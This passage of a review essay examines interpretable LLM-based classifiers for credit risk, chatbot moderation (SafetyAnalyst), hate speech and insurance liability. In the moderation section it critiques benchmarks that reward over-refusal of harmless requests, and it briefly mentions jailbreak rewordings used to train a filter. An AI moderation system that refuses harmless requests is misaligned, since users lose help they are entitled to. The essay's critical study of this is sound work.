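The replacement can also make an explanation less faithful. In one of the paper's examples, a question on whether a text relates to health or medical conditions becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" For a text on health insurance, the answer would presumably be yes to the first question and no to the second. For many pairs of levels, only a little over two thirds of the specific questions clearly implied the broader one, so a fair number of explanations could contain a false statement about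 the text.

Oda and colleagues tested the hierarchy on clustering, search and measuring similarity between texts, but not on a classifier. They measured interpretability by the number of questions somebody would have to read. The broader questions reduced that number with little or no loss of performance. No readers took part, so it is unclear whether people would understand a decision any better.

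## Credit risk: questions revised after each round of errors

BC-LLM replaced one question at a time and sometimes accepted a slightly worse list. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) let an LLM rewrite much of the list at once and keep the new list only if it predicts better than the old one. Their main test is a lending decision, where a refused applicant will want to know why.

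FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, released the data for a 2018 competition on explainable machine learning. They cover 10,459 homeowners who applied for a home equity line of credit (HELOC), a loan of $5,000 to $150,000 secured on the home. Each record has 23 numbers from the applicant's credit report and a label for whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The records contain no text, so Butler and colleagues wrote out each column's name and value for the LLM.

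### One round of revision

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small LLM from Anthropic, writes the questions and also serves as the extractor. Given the task, the labels and some labelled examples, it first writes ten yes/no questions. Each round of revision then works as follows.

1. The extractor answers the current ten questions for every training example, all in one prompt (a later section asks whether this affects the answers).
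2. A program trains a logistic regression on the answers. It measures accuracy by cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the examples, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until each fifth has served as the test.
3. The program collects three kinds of feedback. The errors show which classes the classifier confuses. The activation rates show how often each question gets a yes in each class, and a question with the same rate in every class is useless. The ablation scores show how much accuracy falls when the program removes a question.
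4. The LLM receives this feedback, the regression weights and the lists that recently failed. It keeps the questions with the largest weights and replaces weak ones.
5. The extractor answers the new questions. If cross-validated accuracy rises, the new list replaces the old one. Otherwise the new list joins the failures that the LLM will see in the next round.

Butler and colleagues ran 15 rounds but recommend five to ten. Most of the improvement came early. Ten rounds with 500 examples take about 5,000 LLM calls. After that, each new applicant needs one call, the same as direct classification.

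The ablation scores can mislead the LLM when questions overlap. If two questions both measure credit card debt, removing either one barely changes accuracy, so both may look unnecessary even though the classifier needs one of them.

The LLM sees errors from the same examples that are later used to test whether its new list is better, which does not happen in BC-LLM. The winning list's cross-validated score is therefore likely to be too high. On HELOC, that score ended between 0.69 and 0.74, and accuracy on the test data was 0.69.

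### Results on three tasks

Besides HELOC, Butler and colleagues used AG News, where the classifier sorts news items into four topics, and GoEmotions, where it assigns online comments to seven emotion categories. They took 500 examples from each dataset and set aside 100 of them for testing. The table gives the average percent accuracy over three such splits.

| Method | HELOC | AG News | GoEmotions |
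|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts (TF-IDF) | 62.3 | 80.0 | 31.3 |
| First list of ten questions | 65.3 | 82.7 | 34.7 |
| Evolved list of ten questions | 69.0 | 81.3 | 41.0 |
| Direct classification | 50.7 | 89.7 | 38.7 |

On HELOC, revising the questions raised accuracy by 3.7 points, or about four more people classified correctly in each test set of 100. Chance alone typically moves an accuracy measured on 100 people by four or five points, and the first list's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across splits. The gain may be real, but this experiment can't establish it. The 18-point gap between the evolved list and direct classification is much too large to attribute to chance.

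On AG News, direct classification performs best by a wide margin. An LLM can already recognize sports news, and reducing an article to ten yes/no answers discards most of the information it could use. The ten questions do hardly better than word counts, perhaps because the prompt tells the LLM to write questions about specific words, phrases and names. This makes the answers easy to check but also makes the questions resemble word counts. One of the emotion questions, for example, asks about words such as "nervous", "worried" and "scared".

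Butler and colleagues count GoEmotions as a second win over direct classification, but the difference is seven comments out of 300. They also don't report how common each emotion is in their sample, so readers can't compare 41.0% with a majority-class baseline.

### Why direct classification failed on credit

When asked directly, the LLM called 81% of the people in the HELOC test sets "at risk", although only half of them fell behind. In a typical split, it flagged about 41 of the 50 people who fell behind and about 40 of the 50 who didn't. It therefore said "at risk" too often, and its answers also contained almost no information about who would repay.

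Butler and colleagues argue that overall accuracy hides such a failure and that interpretable questions expose it. Accuracy did hide one in ICE-T's unfair-terms task, where nearly 90% of the sentences were fair, but this test set is balanced, so 50.7% is already visibly no better than chance. Checking each class separately is still useful because it shows that most of the applicants who would have repaid would be refused. However, this check needs only the verdicts and the labels, so a lender could run it on any classifier, with or without sub-questions.

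Butler and colleagues attribute the failure to the LLM's inability to reason reliably about a list of numbers. An earlier experiment makes this hard to accept as a general explanation. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) gave two older LLMs 20 labelled HELOC applicants in the prompt and asked them to classify others directly. GPT-4 was right 68% of the time and GPT-3.5 65%. Bordt and colleagues found no evidence that either model had memorised the dataset, although both could name its columns. With 20 labelled examples, direct classification with GPT-4 did about as well as the ten questions evolved using 400. Butler and colleagues gave their direct classifier no labelled examples, so their comparison has the same weakness as those in ICE-T and CHiLL.

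The column names offer another possible explanation. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, renames FICO's columns. The percentage of accounts never paid late becomes "percentage of legal trades", and the months since the last late payment become "months since last illegal trade". "Trade" is a lenders' term for a credit account. The evolved questions use these odd names, so Butler and colleagues probably worked from this copy.

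If they did, the LLM received some misleading records. In the sample rows that Hugging Face displays, every applicant who has paid 100% of accounts on time has an 8 under "maximum illegal trades". The 8 is evidently a code for a clean history, since applicants with many late accounts have lower numbers, such as 3. But an LLM with no explanation of the codes would naturally read it as eight illegal trades, and might well call the most reliable borrowers risky. None of the ten evolved questions uses this column, which suggests that the search learned to avoid it through feedback from the labels. Running direct classification again with FICO's original names would be an easy way to test this explanation.

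### The ten questions and a refusal

The next table lists the evolved questions, with the renamed columns translated back into ordinary terms. The weights are absolute values, so they show how strongly a yes counts but not in which direction. The last column shows the questions applied to one real applicant from the public sample, who did fall behind on payments.

| Condition | Weight | This applicant |
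|---|---|---|
| Credit card and similar debt above 40% of the limit | 0.652 | 72%: yes |
| Fewer than 15 accounts in good standing | 0.539 | 28: no |
| Last late payment 0 to 12 months ago | 0.505 | 76 months: no |
| Under 90% of accounts never paid late | 0.399 | 93%: no |
| First account under 100 months old, and at least 3 opened in the past year | 0.374 | 169 months, 3 opened: no |
| At least 2 bank accounts close to their credit limit | 0.314 | 3: yes |
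| More than 1 account ever 60 days late | 0.285 | 1: no |
| At least 3 credit inquiries in six months, and at most 25 accounts | 0.131 | 5 inquiries, 30 accounts: no |
| At most 5 accounts, and at least 2 opened in the past year | 0.088 | 30 accounts: no |
| Instalment debt above 85% of the original loans | 0.050 | 83%: no |

All ten conditions describe bad signs, so each yes presumably raises the predicted risk. If so, measured from the score of an applicant whose answers are all no, the yes to the first condition adds 0.652 to this applicant's score, nearly doubling the predicted odds of falling behind, and the yes about accounts near their limit adds 0.314.

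Butler and colleagues give a sample explanation for a refusal, in which the applicant is "classified as at-risk because" of a net fraction of revolving burden above 40, described as high revolving debt, and at least one trade insolvent for over 60 days, described as a moderate delinquency history. They present the explanation as a basis for the notices that US lenders must send, but leave open whether it is legally valid (a later section covers the law).

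Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues argue in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) that a credit officer should understand the main factors behind a decision well enough to contest it. The explanation is much better for this than a bare verdict. The officer can check the 72% against the credit report. If the applicant has since paid the card debt down to 37% of the limit, the officer can change that answer to no and rerun the classifier, which cuts the predicted odds almost in half. The officer can also object to the rule itself, because reducing card debt from 72% to 45% of the limit doesn't lower the predicted odds at all, while reducing it from 41% to 40% lowers them by the full amount.

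The published version has several faults that an officer would need to catch:

- The sample explanation refers to "≥ 1" account over 60 days late, while the list of questions requires "> 1". The applicant in the table has exactly one. The explanation would therefore give this person a reason that, according to the list, played no part in the decision.
- The renamed columns produce false reasons. The third condition comes with the gloss "recent illegal-trade activity", so a lender that copied the wording would accuse a customer of something illegal because of a late payment. The gloss for accounts close to their limit is "multiple lenders stressed", although it is the borrower who is short of credit.
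- Missing data can look like bad behaviour. The dataset uses −9 when an applicant has no credit bureau record. Read literally, −9 is less than 15 accounts in good standing and less than 90% paid on time, so both answers would be yes. About one applicant in 18 has no such record, going by the counts in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026).

Overlapping questions also distort the ranking of reasons, as with ICE-T's three questions about heart medication. A question about card debt has the largest single weight, but three questions concern late payments. If all the weights have the same sign, yes answers to those three contribute 1.19 in total, compared with 0.97 from the two questions about card debt. Late payments would then be the main reason for the refusal, even though card debt comes first on the list.

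*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by grouping related inputs into subscales. The model shows the most important group first, then the most important factors within it. Chen, Lin and colleagues also force the predicted risk to rise whenever a factor such as late payment gets worse, which they consider a requirement for lending models. Butler and colleagues impose no such constraint, and without the signs of the weights nobody can tell whether their classifier satisfies it.

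### What the LLM adds to a table of numbers

Every condition in the table compares numbers that are already in columns, so a line of code could answer each question without mistakes and without an LLM. On this dataset, a lender could therefore remove the opaque step from text to answers and keep the same questions and weights. Comparing the code's answers with Claude Haiku 4.5's would also show how often the model misread a number. Butler and colleagues recommend checking the extractor's accuracy separately from the classifier's, but they don't report having done so.

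Ordinary interpretable models also predict at least as well. One is a pair of rules from IBM researchers, each with three conditions. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that it is 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. According to *TED* (2018), one of the rules predicts repayment for applicants who have at least 23 accounts in good standing, card debt of at most 63% of the limit, and an external risk estimate of at least 70 (a ready-made score in the data, where higher means safer). A slightly different pair of rules in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) is 71% accurate and allows only seven different explanations for a refusal, few enough for a customer to read in a minute. Each explanation names the conditions that the applicant failed.

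Bordt and colleagues also trained two conventional models, logistic regression and an ensemble of decision trees, and both reached 72%. The majority-class baseline for the full dataset is 52.2%, based on the class counts in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021).

These figures don't prove that the evolved questions are worse. Bordt and colleagues trained their conventional models on the whole dataset apart from a test set, while the evolved questions had only 400 applicants. The test sets were also so small that a true accuracy of 72% would be compatible with a measured 69%. A fair test would train a logistic regression on the original columns for the same 400 people. Butler and colleagues trained theirs on word counts, which represent a credit record poorly because they treat "72" and "73" as unrelated words. Beating that baseline by seven points is weak evidence that a lender needs the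 LLM.

Unlike the IBM rules, the ten questions don't use the external risk estimate. This is useful because the estimate is another model's score, which predicts well but is a poor reason to give a customer, much like an LLM's rating of a patient's risk of death. Three of the LLM's questions also combine columns, such as many recent inquiries and few accounts. A standard scorecard can't represent such combinations because it adds up separate points for each column. However, two of these three questions have weights below 0.14.

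Ordinary code is better suited than the LLM to choosing thresholds. The program that Chen and colleagues used tries different thresholds for each column and keeps those that best separate good borrowers from bad ones. For the external risk estimate, it chose 64, 71, 76 and 81. An estimate of 33 adds 1.80 risk points, 72 adds 0.27, and 85 subtracts 1.09. The LLM mostly chose round numbers such as 15, 40, 90 and 100 and used one threshold per question, so moderate and extreme values on the same side of it count the same.

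The method makes more sense for documents without columns. Butler and colleagues say this is how it differs from earlier systems, in which an LLM writes code to transform a table. A lender might, for instance, apply it to an applicant's letter explaining a missed payment. But their tests on real text covered only news topics and emotions, where direct classification either did clearly better than the evolved questions or came within seven comments of them.

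These accuracies don't show how a classifier would perform on a lender's actual customers. Far fewer than half of ordinary borrowers default, and Chen and colleagues explain that FICO had already selected these applicants as risky. Suppose that 5% of applicants would fall behind, and that the classifier is correct for 69% of those who would and 69% of those who would not. Out of 1,000 applicants, it would flag about 35 who would fall behind and about 295 who would not. Unless the lender raised the threshold for refusal, about nine in ten refusal letters would explain the decision to someone who would not have fallen behind.

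### How much did the revisions change?

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of what the search found. According to the text, only two of the ten original HELOC questions survived, but the figure comparing the lists labels seven as retained and three as new. This matters for the claim that the search found the useful thresholds through feedback from errors. If seven survived, the LLM wrote most of the decision rule in its first attempt, and the 15 rounds only adjusted it.

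The results for AG News are also confusing. According to a note beside the final list, no later version improved on the first one, so the algorithm should have returned the first list unchanged, with the same accuracy. Yet Butler and colleagues report that only one of the original ten questions survived and that the evolved list scored 1.4 points lower. Perhaps these statements describe different runs, since they repeated the search with three random seeds.

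Outsiders can't easily settle such questions, because the researchers have not released their source code. But they provide the algorithm, shortened prompts and most of the settings, and the datasets are public, so someone could repeat the experiment at modest cost. Butler and colleagues tested only Claude Haiku 4.5, so the failure of direct classification and the gain from revising the questions may both be specific to that model. A repetition could check this by also using a second LLM.

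## Moderating chatbot prompts by listing harms and benefits (SafetyAnalyst)

The credit classifier used ten questions per applicant, whereas SafetyAnalyst produces several hundred answers per text, and the number varies between texts.

Companies that run chatbots use moderation models to decide which requests the chatbot should refuse. Most of these models are LLMs trained to classify requests directly, so a company that wants stricter rules on violence for a children's service has to retrain the model. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) designed *SafetyAnalyst* so that companies could read and edit its rules. It lists the harms and benefits that could follow if the chatbot complied with a request, scores each one, and adds up the scores.

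### From a prompt to a score

The extractor assumes that the chatbot gives a helpful, detailed reply. It then builds what the researchers call a harm-benefit tree.

1. It lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone whom the reply might affect.
2. For each stakeholder, it lists actions that might harm them, using fixed categories such as deception or privacy, and actions that might benefit them, in its own words.
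3. For each action, it lists the effects on that stakeholder. There are 15 types of harm, from death to passing emotional upset, and 15 types of benefit.
4. It labels each effect as low (under 30%), medium or high (over 70%) in likelihood, as minor, significant, substantial or major in severity, and as immediate or later.

With GPT-4o this takes 2,981 queries and costs $3.20, apparently for a single prompt. Li and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o and four other large models only to generate training data, which came to 18.5 million features (stakeholders, actions, effects and labels) for 18,901 prompts. Most of the prompts came from WildJailbreak, a synthetic collection of harmful and harmless requests. They then trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to write such trees, one copy for harms and the other for benefits. They also trained the copies on 13,838 jailbreaks (requests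 reworded to get past a filter), each paired with the tree for its original wording, so that the models would learn to produce the same tree despite the rewording.

The final classifier adds up the effects:

$$H = \sum_{i} a_i\, \ell_i\, s_i\, t_i\, d_i$$

The sum runs over every effect $i$ in the tree. For a harm, $a_i$ is the weight of the action's category and $d_i$ is 1. For a benefit, $a_i$ is −1 and $d_i$ is a discount. The weights $\ell_i$ and $s_i$ depend on the effect's likelihood and severity, and $t_i$ is 1 for an immediate effect and a discount for a later one. The system classifies a prompt as harmful if $H$ is above 0.

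SafetyAnalyst has 28 adjustable weights, all between 0 and 1. Sixteen are for the categories of harmful action, five for the likelihood and severity of harms, and five for the likelihood and severity of benefits. The other two are discounts, one for benefits and one for later effects. Li and colleagues fitted all 28 to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that they had kept out of the extractor's training data. They treated $H$ as log odds, as in logistic regression, but used no intercept, so an empty tree scores exactly 0.

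As an invented example, suppose a user asks how pickpockets choose their victims, and the extractor lists only five effects. The weights are 0.6 for criminal activities, 0.3 for a medium likelihood, 0.01 for a low likelihood, and 0.5 for a later effect. All other weights are 1, except that benefits have the fitted discount of about 0.076.

| Who | Effect | Labels | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
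| Tourists | Lose money to thieves | medium, significant, immediate | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.180 |
| Tourists | Become anxious about travelling | low, significant, later | 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.003 |
| User | Learns what to watch for | high, significant, immediate | −0.076 | −0.076 |
| User's family | Keep their belongings safe | high, significant, later | −0.076 × 0.5 | −0.038 |
| Transport staff | Can warn passengers | high, significant, immediate | −0.076 | −0.076 |
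| **Total** | | | | **−0.007** |

The total is just below 0, so the chatbot may answer.

### A benchmark with few harmless prompts

Li and colleagues report that SafetyAnalyst achieved an average F1 of 0.812 on public benchmarks, compared with 0.717 for WildGuard, the best of the specialised moderation models they tested. Direct classification with GPT-4 scored 0.816. They write on their project page that SafetyAnalyst did better than existing moderation systems on all benchmarks, but the table on the same page shows WildGuard ahead on four of the six test sets. Here are the main scores, as percentages.

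| Test set | Prompts | Flag every prompt | SafetyAnalyst | WildGuard | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 100 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| HarmBench | 159 | 100 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 100 |
| WildGuardTest, plain | 960 | – | 90.9 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 796 | – | 79.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 100 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,450 | 100 | 75.4 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
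| **Average, weighted by prompts** | **17,159** | **at least 89.8** | **81.2** | **71.7** | **81.6** |

The paper does not include the third column. Only WildGuardTest contains harmless prompts. The other sets supply 90% of the prompts, and a program that flags everything gets a perfect F1 on them. Its average F1 would be higher than any real system's, even though a chatbot using it would refuse harmless requests, such as one for a recipe. The headline average therefore mostly measures how readily a system flags prompts. On WildGuardTest, where false alarms lower the score, SafetyAnalyst does worse than both WildGuard and GPT-4.

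Almost all of SafetyAnalyst's lead over WildGuard comes from SORRY-Bench, which makes up 55% of the prompts. If all six sets counted equally, WildGuard would average 87.0 and SafetyAnalyst 86.6. The scores imply that SafetyAnalyst caught about 61% of the harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench and WildGuard about 41%. WildGuard failed on some prompts in Marathi, Malayalam and Tamil. SafetyAnalyst did best on prompts that use persuasion, such as claiming that an expert has endorsed the request.

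The two small models came close to GPT-4, which is useful because an operator can run them on its own hardware. They are slow because they have to write out the whole tree. SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per prompt, or about half that if the two models run in parallel, compared with 0.22 seconds for WildGuard.

These results are for models available in 2024, so they are weak evidence of how the method would compare with current ones. Researchers still use WildGuard for measurement. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), for example, uses it to count harmful replies before and after changes to a model's internal components. Some later work on moderation examines the model's internal state instead of listing consequences. *ForeSight* (2026) describes a monitor that finds a "risk direction" in that state at the first token of the model's reply. Shifting the state away from that direction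 reduced the share of harmful replies from 79.3% to 70.0%. A random shift reduced it to 74.4%, so about half of the drop may have little to do with risk. A moderator also can't check a risk direction against the prompt, as they could a listed consequence.

### What the weights mean

Defamation has the highest fitted action weight, followed by child harm, self-harm, political usage and criminal activities. Low-likelihood effects and minor harms have almost no weight. The other three severity levels are weighted equally, so a harm that can be reversed with effort counts as much as a catastrophic, irreversible one. A benefit counts only 7.59% as much as a harm, so it would take 14 likely, immediate benefits to outweigh one likely, immediate harm with an action weight of 1.

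Li and colleagues interpret the weights as the values of whoever labelled WildJailbreak, and suggest that those labels underweight the benefits of a helpful answer. However, the weights also depend on how many effects the extractor lists. The next table estimates the size of a typical tree by multiplying the published averages for stakeholders, actions and effects.

| Extractor | Harms, harmful prompts | Benefits, harmful prompts | Harms, harmless prompts | Benefits, harmless prompts |
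|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 413 | 332 | 148 | 166 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 127 | 124 | 46 | 74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 242 | 292 | 113 | 272 |
| SafetyAnalyst's two models | 211 | 205 | 89 | 184 |

SafetyAnalyst's models list more than twice as many harms for harmful prompts as for harmless ones, but about the same number of benefits for both. Benefits therefore do little to distinguish the two groups, so fitting the model would give them a low weight even if the people who labelled the prompts cared about them a lot.

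Defamation may rank high for a similar reason. If the extractor lists forty effects for a typical request about violence but only four for a typical defamation request, each defamation effect needs a larger weight to bring the total above 0. The ranking would then be no evidence of whether defamation is worse than harming a child.

The action weights also matter less than their prominence suggests. The researchers shuffled one kind of label at a time across prompts and measured F1 on 300 test prompts from WildJailbreak. Shuffling the likelihood labels reduced F1 from 0.888 to 0.766. Shuffling the action categories reduced it only to 0.874, and shuffling the severity labels raised it slightly, to 0.891. Many rankings of the 16 categories would presumably predict about equally well, just as BC-LLM found many interchangeable sets of questions.

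### Changing the policy by hand

Operators who disagree with the weights can edit them. The paper's example is the prompt "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", which WildJailbreak labels safe. SafetyAnalyst also classifies it as safe, but only narrowly, with a score of −0.05. The largest harm, which contributes 0.21, is damage to the social standing of people who might fall for a scam. Two possible financial losses contribute 0.07 each. All three harms belong to the deception category, which must have a weight of about 0.21 here.

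If a bank wanted its chatbot to be more careful, it could raise the deception weight to 0.25. These three harms would then be worth 0.42 instead of 0.35, the total would rise to about 0.02, and the system would block the prompt. The same change would affect every other prompt with a deception harm. To check the consequences in advance, the bank could store the trees for last month's prompts, recalculate the scores without running an LLM again, and read the prompts whose verdicts changed. With a model like WildGuard, the bank would have to collect new labels and retrain. The ability to adjust weights without retraining is probably SafetyAnalyst's best feature, although the researchers did not test it with any operator or community.

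The example also exposes two problems with the published weights. Li and colleagues suggest that a business could raise the weight for financial property loss, but no such weight exists, because none of the 28 weights belongs to a type of effect. A death and a damaged reputation therefore earn the same points if they result from the same category of action, have the same likelihood and timing, and are both more than minor. An operator that wanted to treat deaths more seriously would have to add a weight.

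The second problem is that the top three benefits in the example are each worth −0.13, but a discount of 7.59% limits each benefit to −0.076. Applying that limit to these three benefits alone would raise the total to about 0.11 and change the prompt's classification to harmful. The example probably uses a different version of the weights.

### An exact explanation with 400 parts

A tree with ten stakeholders, three to ten actions for each and three to seven effects for each action has between 90 and 700 leaves. By the estimates above, SafetyAnalyst writes about 415 for a harmful prompt. The contribution of every leaf is exact, so in one sense the step from answers to decision is as open to inspection as the heart clinic's three-question regression. But no moderator will read 415 reasons for refusing one request, and a user who appeals against the refusal won't either. (How many factors people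 can use is a question for the next section.)

Showing only the largest leaves, as in the phishing example, is easy to read but can omit most of the score. Grouping the leaves works better, as in the credit model with subscales. An operator could add up the points within each of the 16 categories of harmful action and put all the benefits into a seventeenth total. These totals sum exactly to $H$, and most would be close to 0 for any one prompt.

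Even with grouping, the score depends on how many effects the extractor lists, because it is a sum over them. In the pickpocket example, if the extractor had also listed commuters, who might lose money in the same way as tourists, the total would have risen by 0.18, from −0.007 to 0.173. The chatbot would then have refused, although the request and its likely consequences are the same. In the phishing example, one more financial loss worth 0.07 would have been enough to change the decision.

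The weights are therefore specific to one extractor. GPT-4o lists about three times as many harms as Gemini for harmful prompts, though the two models saw partly different prompts. Li and colleagues fitted separate weights to the trees from several models, and the resulting classifiers had F1 scores between 0.877 and 0.918. An operator that replaces its extractor will have to refit the weights, and any weight it set by hand will no longer mean the same thing.

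Correcting a decision is also harder than it was for the cardiologist, who could reverse one by changing two answers. A quarter of WildJailbreak prompts score above 3.71. If every harm in one of these prompts' trees added 0.07 to the score, a moderator would have to delete at least 53 harms to change the verdict.

The length of the list may also leak the LLM's own judgement of the request. Harmful requests probably do have more bad consequences, but an LLM that has already recognised a request as harmful may list more harms for that reason alone. The classifier could then rely on the list's length, and the individual harms would explain little of its decision. A classifier that counts the listed harms and ignores their labels would help test this. The shuffling experiment shows that the likelihood labels matter, so the count can't explain all of the classifier's performance, but Li and colleagues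 don't report how well the count alone performs.

### Are the listed harms plausible?

The researchers asked 126 paid online workers to rate samples of the features. For SafetyAnalyst's own trees, the workers judged 76.5% of stakeholders plausible, but only 54.4% of harmful effects and 56.1% of beneficial ones. They found the likelihood label reasonable for 73.4% of the harms and 65.9% of the benefits. These percentages exclude "unsure" answers and count "somewhat plausible" as agreement. Li and colleagues describe the result as broad agreement and attribute some of the variation to differences in people's values. It is still a poor result for an explanation, because nearly half the harms that raise the score did not seem plausible to the workers.

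A tree in the paper lists some implausible benefits of complying with a user who asks for a text arguing that businesses should not hire homeless people. One is that government agencies could use the chatbot's harmful reply as evidence for better regulation of AI. Another is that the chatbot could educate the user about harmful stereotypes, which contradicts the assumption that it complies with the request. Both lower the harmfulness score a little.

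The workers could not rate anything SafetyAnalyst failed to list. For example, when a prompt asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under twelve months, SafetyAnalyst did not list any physical harm to the babies, although honey can cause infant botulism. Changing the weights would not fix this, because the formula can't weigh a harm that isn't in the tree. Whether other decisions are errors depends on the operator's standards, as with a request to explain self-harm without advocating it.

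The SafetyAnalyst paper acknowledges that adding up harms and benefits is not enough for safe decisions, because some values can't be traded against each other and some harms can't be expressed as numbers. It also warns that someone could set the weights to serve harmful or biased preferences.

### Adjectives as sub-questions

A fixed list of sub-questions avoids the problem of counting, because a longer answer from the LLM can't raise the score. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) uses such a list to recognise hate speech and counter-speech (replies that oppose hate speech). Each sub-question asks whether an adjective, such as "insulting" or "conciliatory", describes a comment. Social scientists helped to choose the adjectives. Llama 3.1 receives a separate prompt for each one, and the answer is the probability that its reply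 begins with "yes", much as in CHiLL.

Macro-F1 averaged 0.685 over five datasets, compared with 0.713 for the best conventional network trained on the comments. Direct classification with the same Llama model averaged 0.424, though the model was given no labelled examples. GPT-4o with five examples in the prompt reached 0.660.

The final classifier is harder to read than SafetyAnalyst's formula. It rescales each adjective's score in a way that depends on all the others, then passes the results through a hidden layer. The explanation lists the adjectives with the largest rescaled scores but leaves out how the hidden layer uses them. "Exclusionary" appears in the top ten for all three of the paper's sample comments, one hateful, one neutral and one counter-speech, so it can't explain why they received different labels. A logistic regression on the same adjectives averaged 0.670, which is 0.015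 lower than the final classifier, and would give moderators a positive or negative weight for every adjective.

Fifteen colleagues of the researchers rated the top five adjectives for a sample of counter-speech, judging 42% relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. They judged 62% relevant for replies that cite facts, but only 25% for replies that ask a question. The study did not include randomly chosen adjectives for comparison, so it is unclear how well a list of generally suitable adjectives would have scored.

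As with the other extractors, some answers describe the wrong thing. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues found that "sexist" was among the main adjectives for an abusive comment that was not sexist but replied to a message that was. A moderator could spot this error in seconds, because there are only ten adjectives to check and the earlier message is on the screen.

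## Insurance liability: what people do with the factors

Moderators could easily check ten adjectives against a comment, but they might not notice a wrong one. Most of the systems described so far were never tested with their intended users. *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off* (Kenny and Shah, 2024) is an exception, as it tested its system with claims adjusters at an insurance company. Such a test can measure whether experts can read the factors, whether they decide better with them, and whether they notice when a factor is wrong, but a good result on one of these is little evidence of a good result on the others.

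### Eight concepts inside BERT

The task is to read an account of a collision between two cars and decide whether the insured driver is liable. The insurer's records list that driver's share of the blame as a percentage. Kenny and Shah turned these percentages into three classes, not liable (0%), split liability (1% to 99%) and liable (100%). They kept 14,000 accounts in each class, so always giving the same answer would be right a third of the time.

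According to the paper, insurers must base such decisions on permitted facts, such as running a red light, not on a driver's gender or nationality. A domain expert therefore defined eight concepts, four for each vehicle: the driver was liable, was not liable, took defensive action, or took none. Two outside firms marked the sentences that express these concepts in another 2,000 accounts.

Nobody puts these concepts to an LLM as questions. They form an internal layer on top of BERT, which works as follows.

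1. BERT turns each sentence of an account into 768 numbers, and a small network for each concept compresses them to 16.
2. For each concept, the program averages the numbers for all the sentences that the firms marked with it. The result is the concept's prototype.
3. The program measures the squared distance $d^2$ between each sentence and each prototype and converts it into a similarity, $\ln\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It keeps the highest similarity for each concept.
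4. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the eight similarities. An expert set every weight to +1 or −1 before training, and training could change its size but not its sign.

Suppose a sentence says the insured driver ran a red light, and its squared distance from the "insured vehicle liable" prototype is 0.1. Its similarity to the prototype is then about 2.4. With weights of +1 and −1, this adds 2.4 to the score for "liable" and subtracts 2.4 from the score for "not liable". A sentence about the police arriving, at a squared distance of 4, would have a similarity of only 0.22.

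The fixed signs rule out backwards weights like the one for consolidation in CHiLL's pneumonia model, but these factors are otherwise less useful than answers to sub-questions. A similarity of 2.4 is as hard to correct as one of CHiLL's continuous answers. The concepts are also very broad because the researchers wanted them to apply to many accidents. If the explanation for "liable" is that the account resembles sentences about a liable driver, the adjuster learns which sentence to read but not what the driver did wrong. BERT's numbers are also opaque, so a mention of nationality could still move a sentence closer to a prototype.

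### What the constraint costs

An ordinary BERT classifier got 68.68% of the test accounts right, and the constrained one got 60.75%. The loss of 7.93 points is about 167 more mistakes on roughly 2,100 accounts. (The paper's headline figure of 7.34 points averages this with a loss of 6.75 on a public set of beer reviews.)

Kenny and Shah call this a trade-off between regulation and performance. They argue that a model confined to permitted features can't do better than one free to use any feature. But unlike ordinary BERT, the constrained model also reads each sentence separately from the rest of the account. Their other experiments let us separate the two effects. In the table, the "free" models have the same kind of layer but learn their own prototypes and weights. The last column gives the share of marked sentences for which the right concept had the highest similarity. Guessing would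 get 12.5%.

| Model | Reads sentences | Liability accuracy | Right concept first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | in context | 68.68% | – |
| Free prototypes | in context | 69.01% | 12.27% |
| Free prototypes | separately | 63.29% | 7.27% |
| Prescribed concepts | in context | 66.28% | 19.77% |
| Prescribed concepts | separately | 60.75% | 45.90% |

Prescribing the concepts lowers performance by 2.5 to 2.7 points, and reading the sentences separately lowers it by 5.5 to 5.7. About two thirds of the total loss therefore comes from ignoring context. Context matters in an accident report because a reader can't tell from "he braked too late" alone which driver braked. The researchers preferred the version that reads sentences separately because it was much better at recognising the concepts.

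Even so, it ranks the right concept first for only 45.9% of the marked sentences. Kenny and Shah consider this reasonable because the two firms agreed on only 61.2% of the concepts, and 45.9% is three quarters of that. The comparison is loose because agreement between people and the ranking of prototypes are different measures. Counting only the top-ranked concept may also be too strict, because one sentence can express both that the insured driver was liable and that the claimant was not. Still, an insurer that has to prove which concepts it used should worry more about the 45.9% than about the lost accuracy.

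### Eight adjusters, one mistake

In the pilot study, eight adjusters each classified eight real accounts, four with the model's help and four without. For half the adjusters, the researchers swapped the two sets of accounts. When adjusters had help, they saw the model's verdict and a highlight on the sentence that most influenced that verdict. They did not see all eight similarities or the weights, and they could not correct anything.

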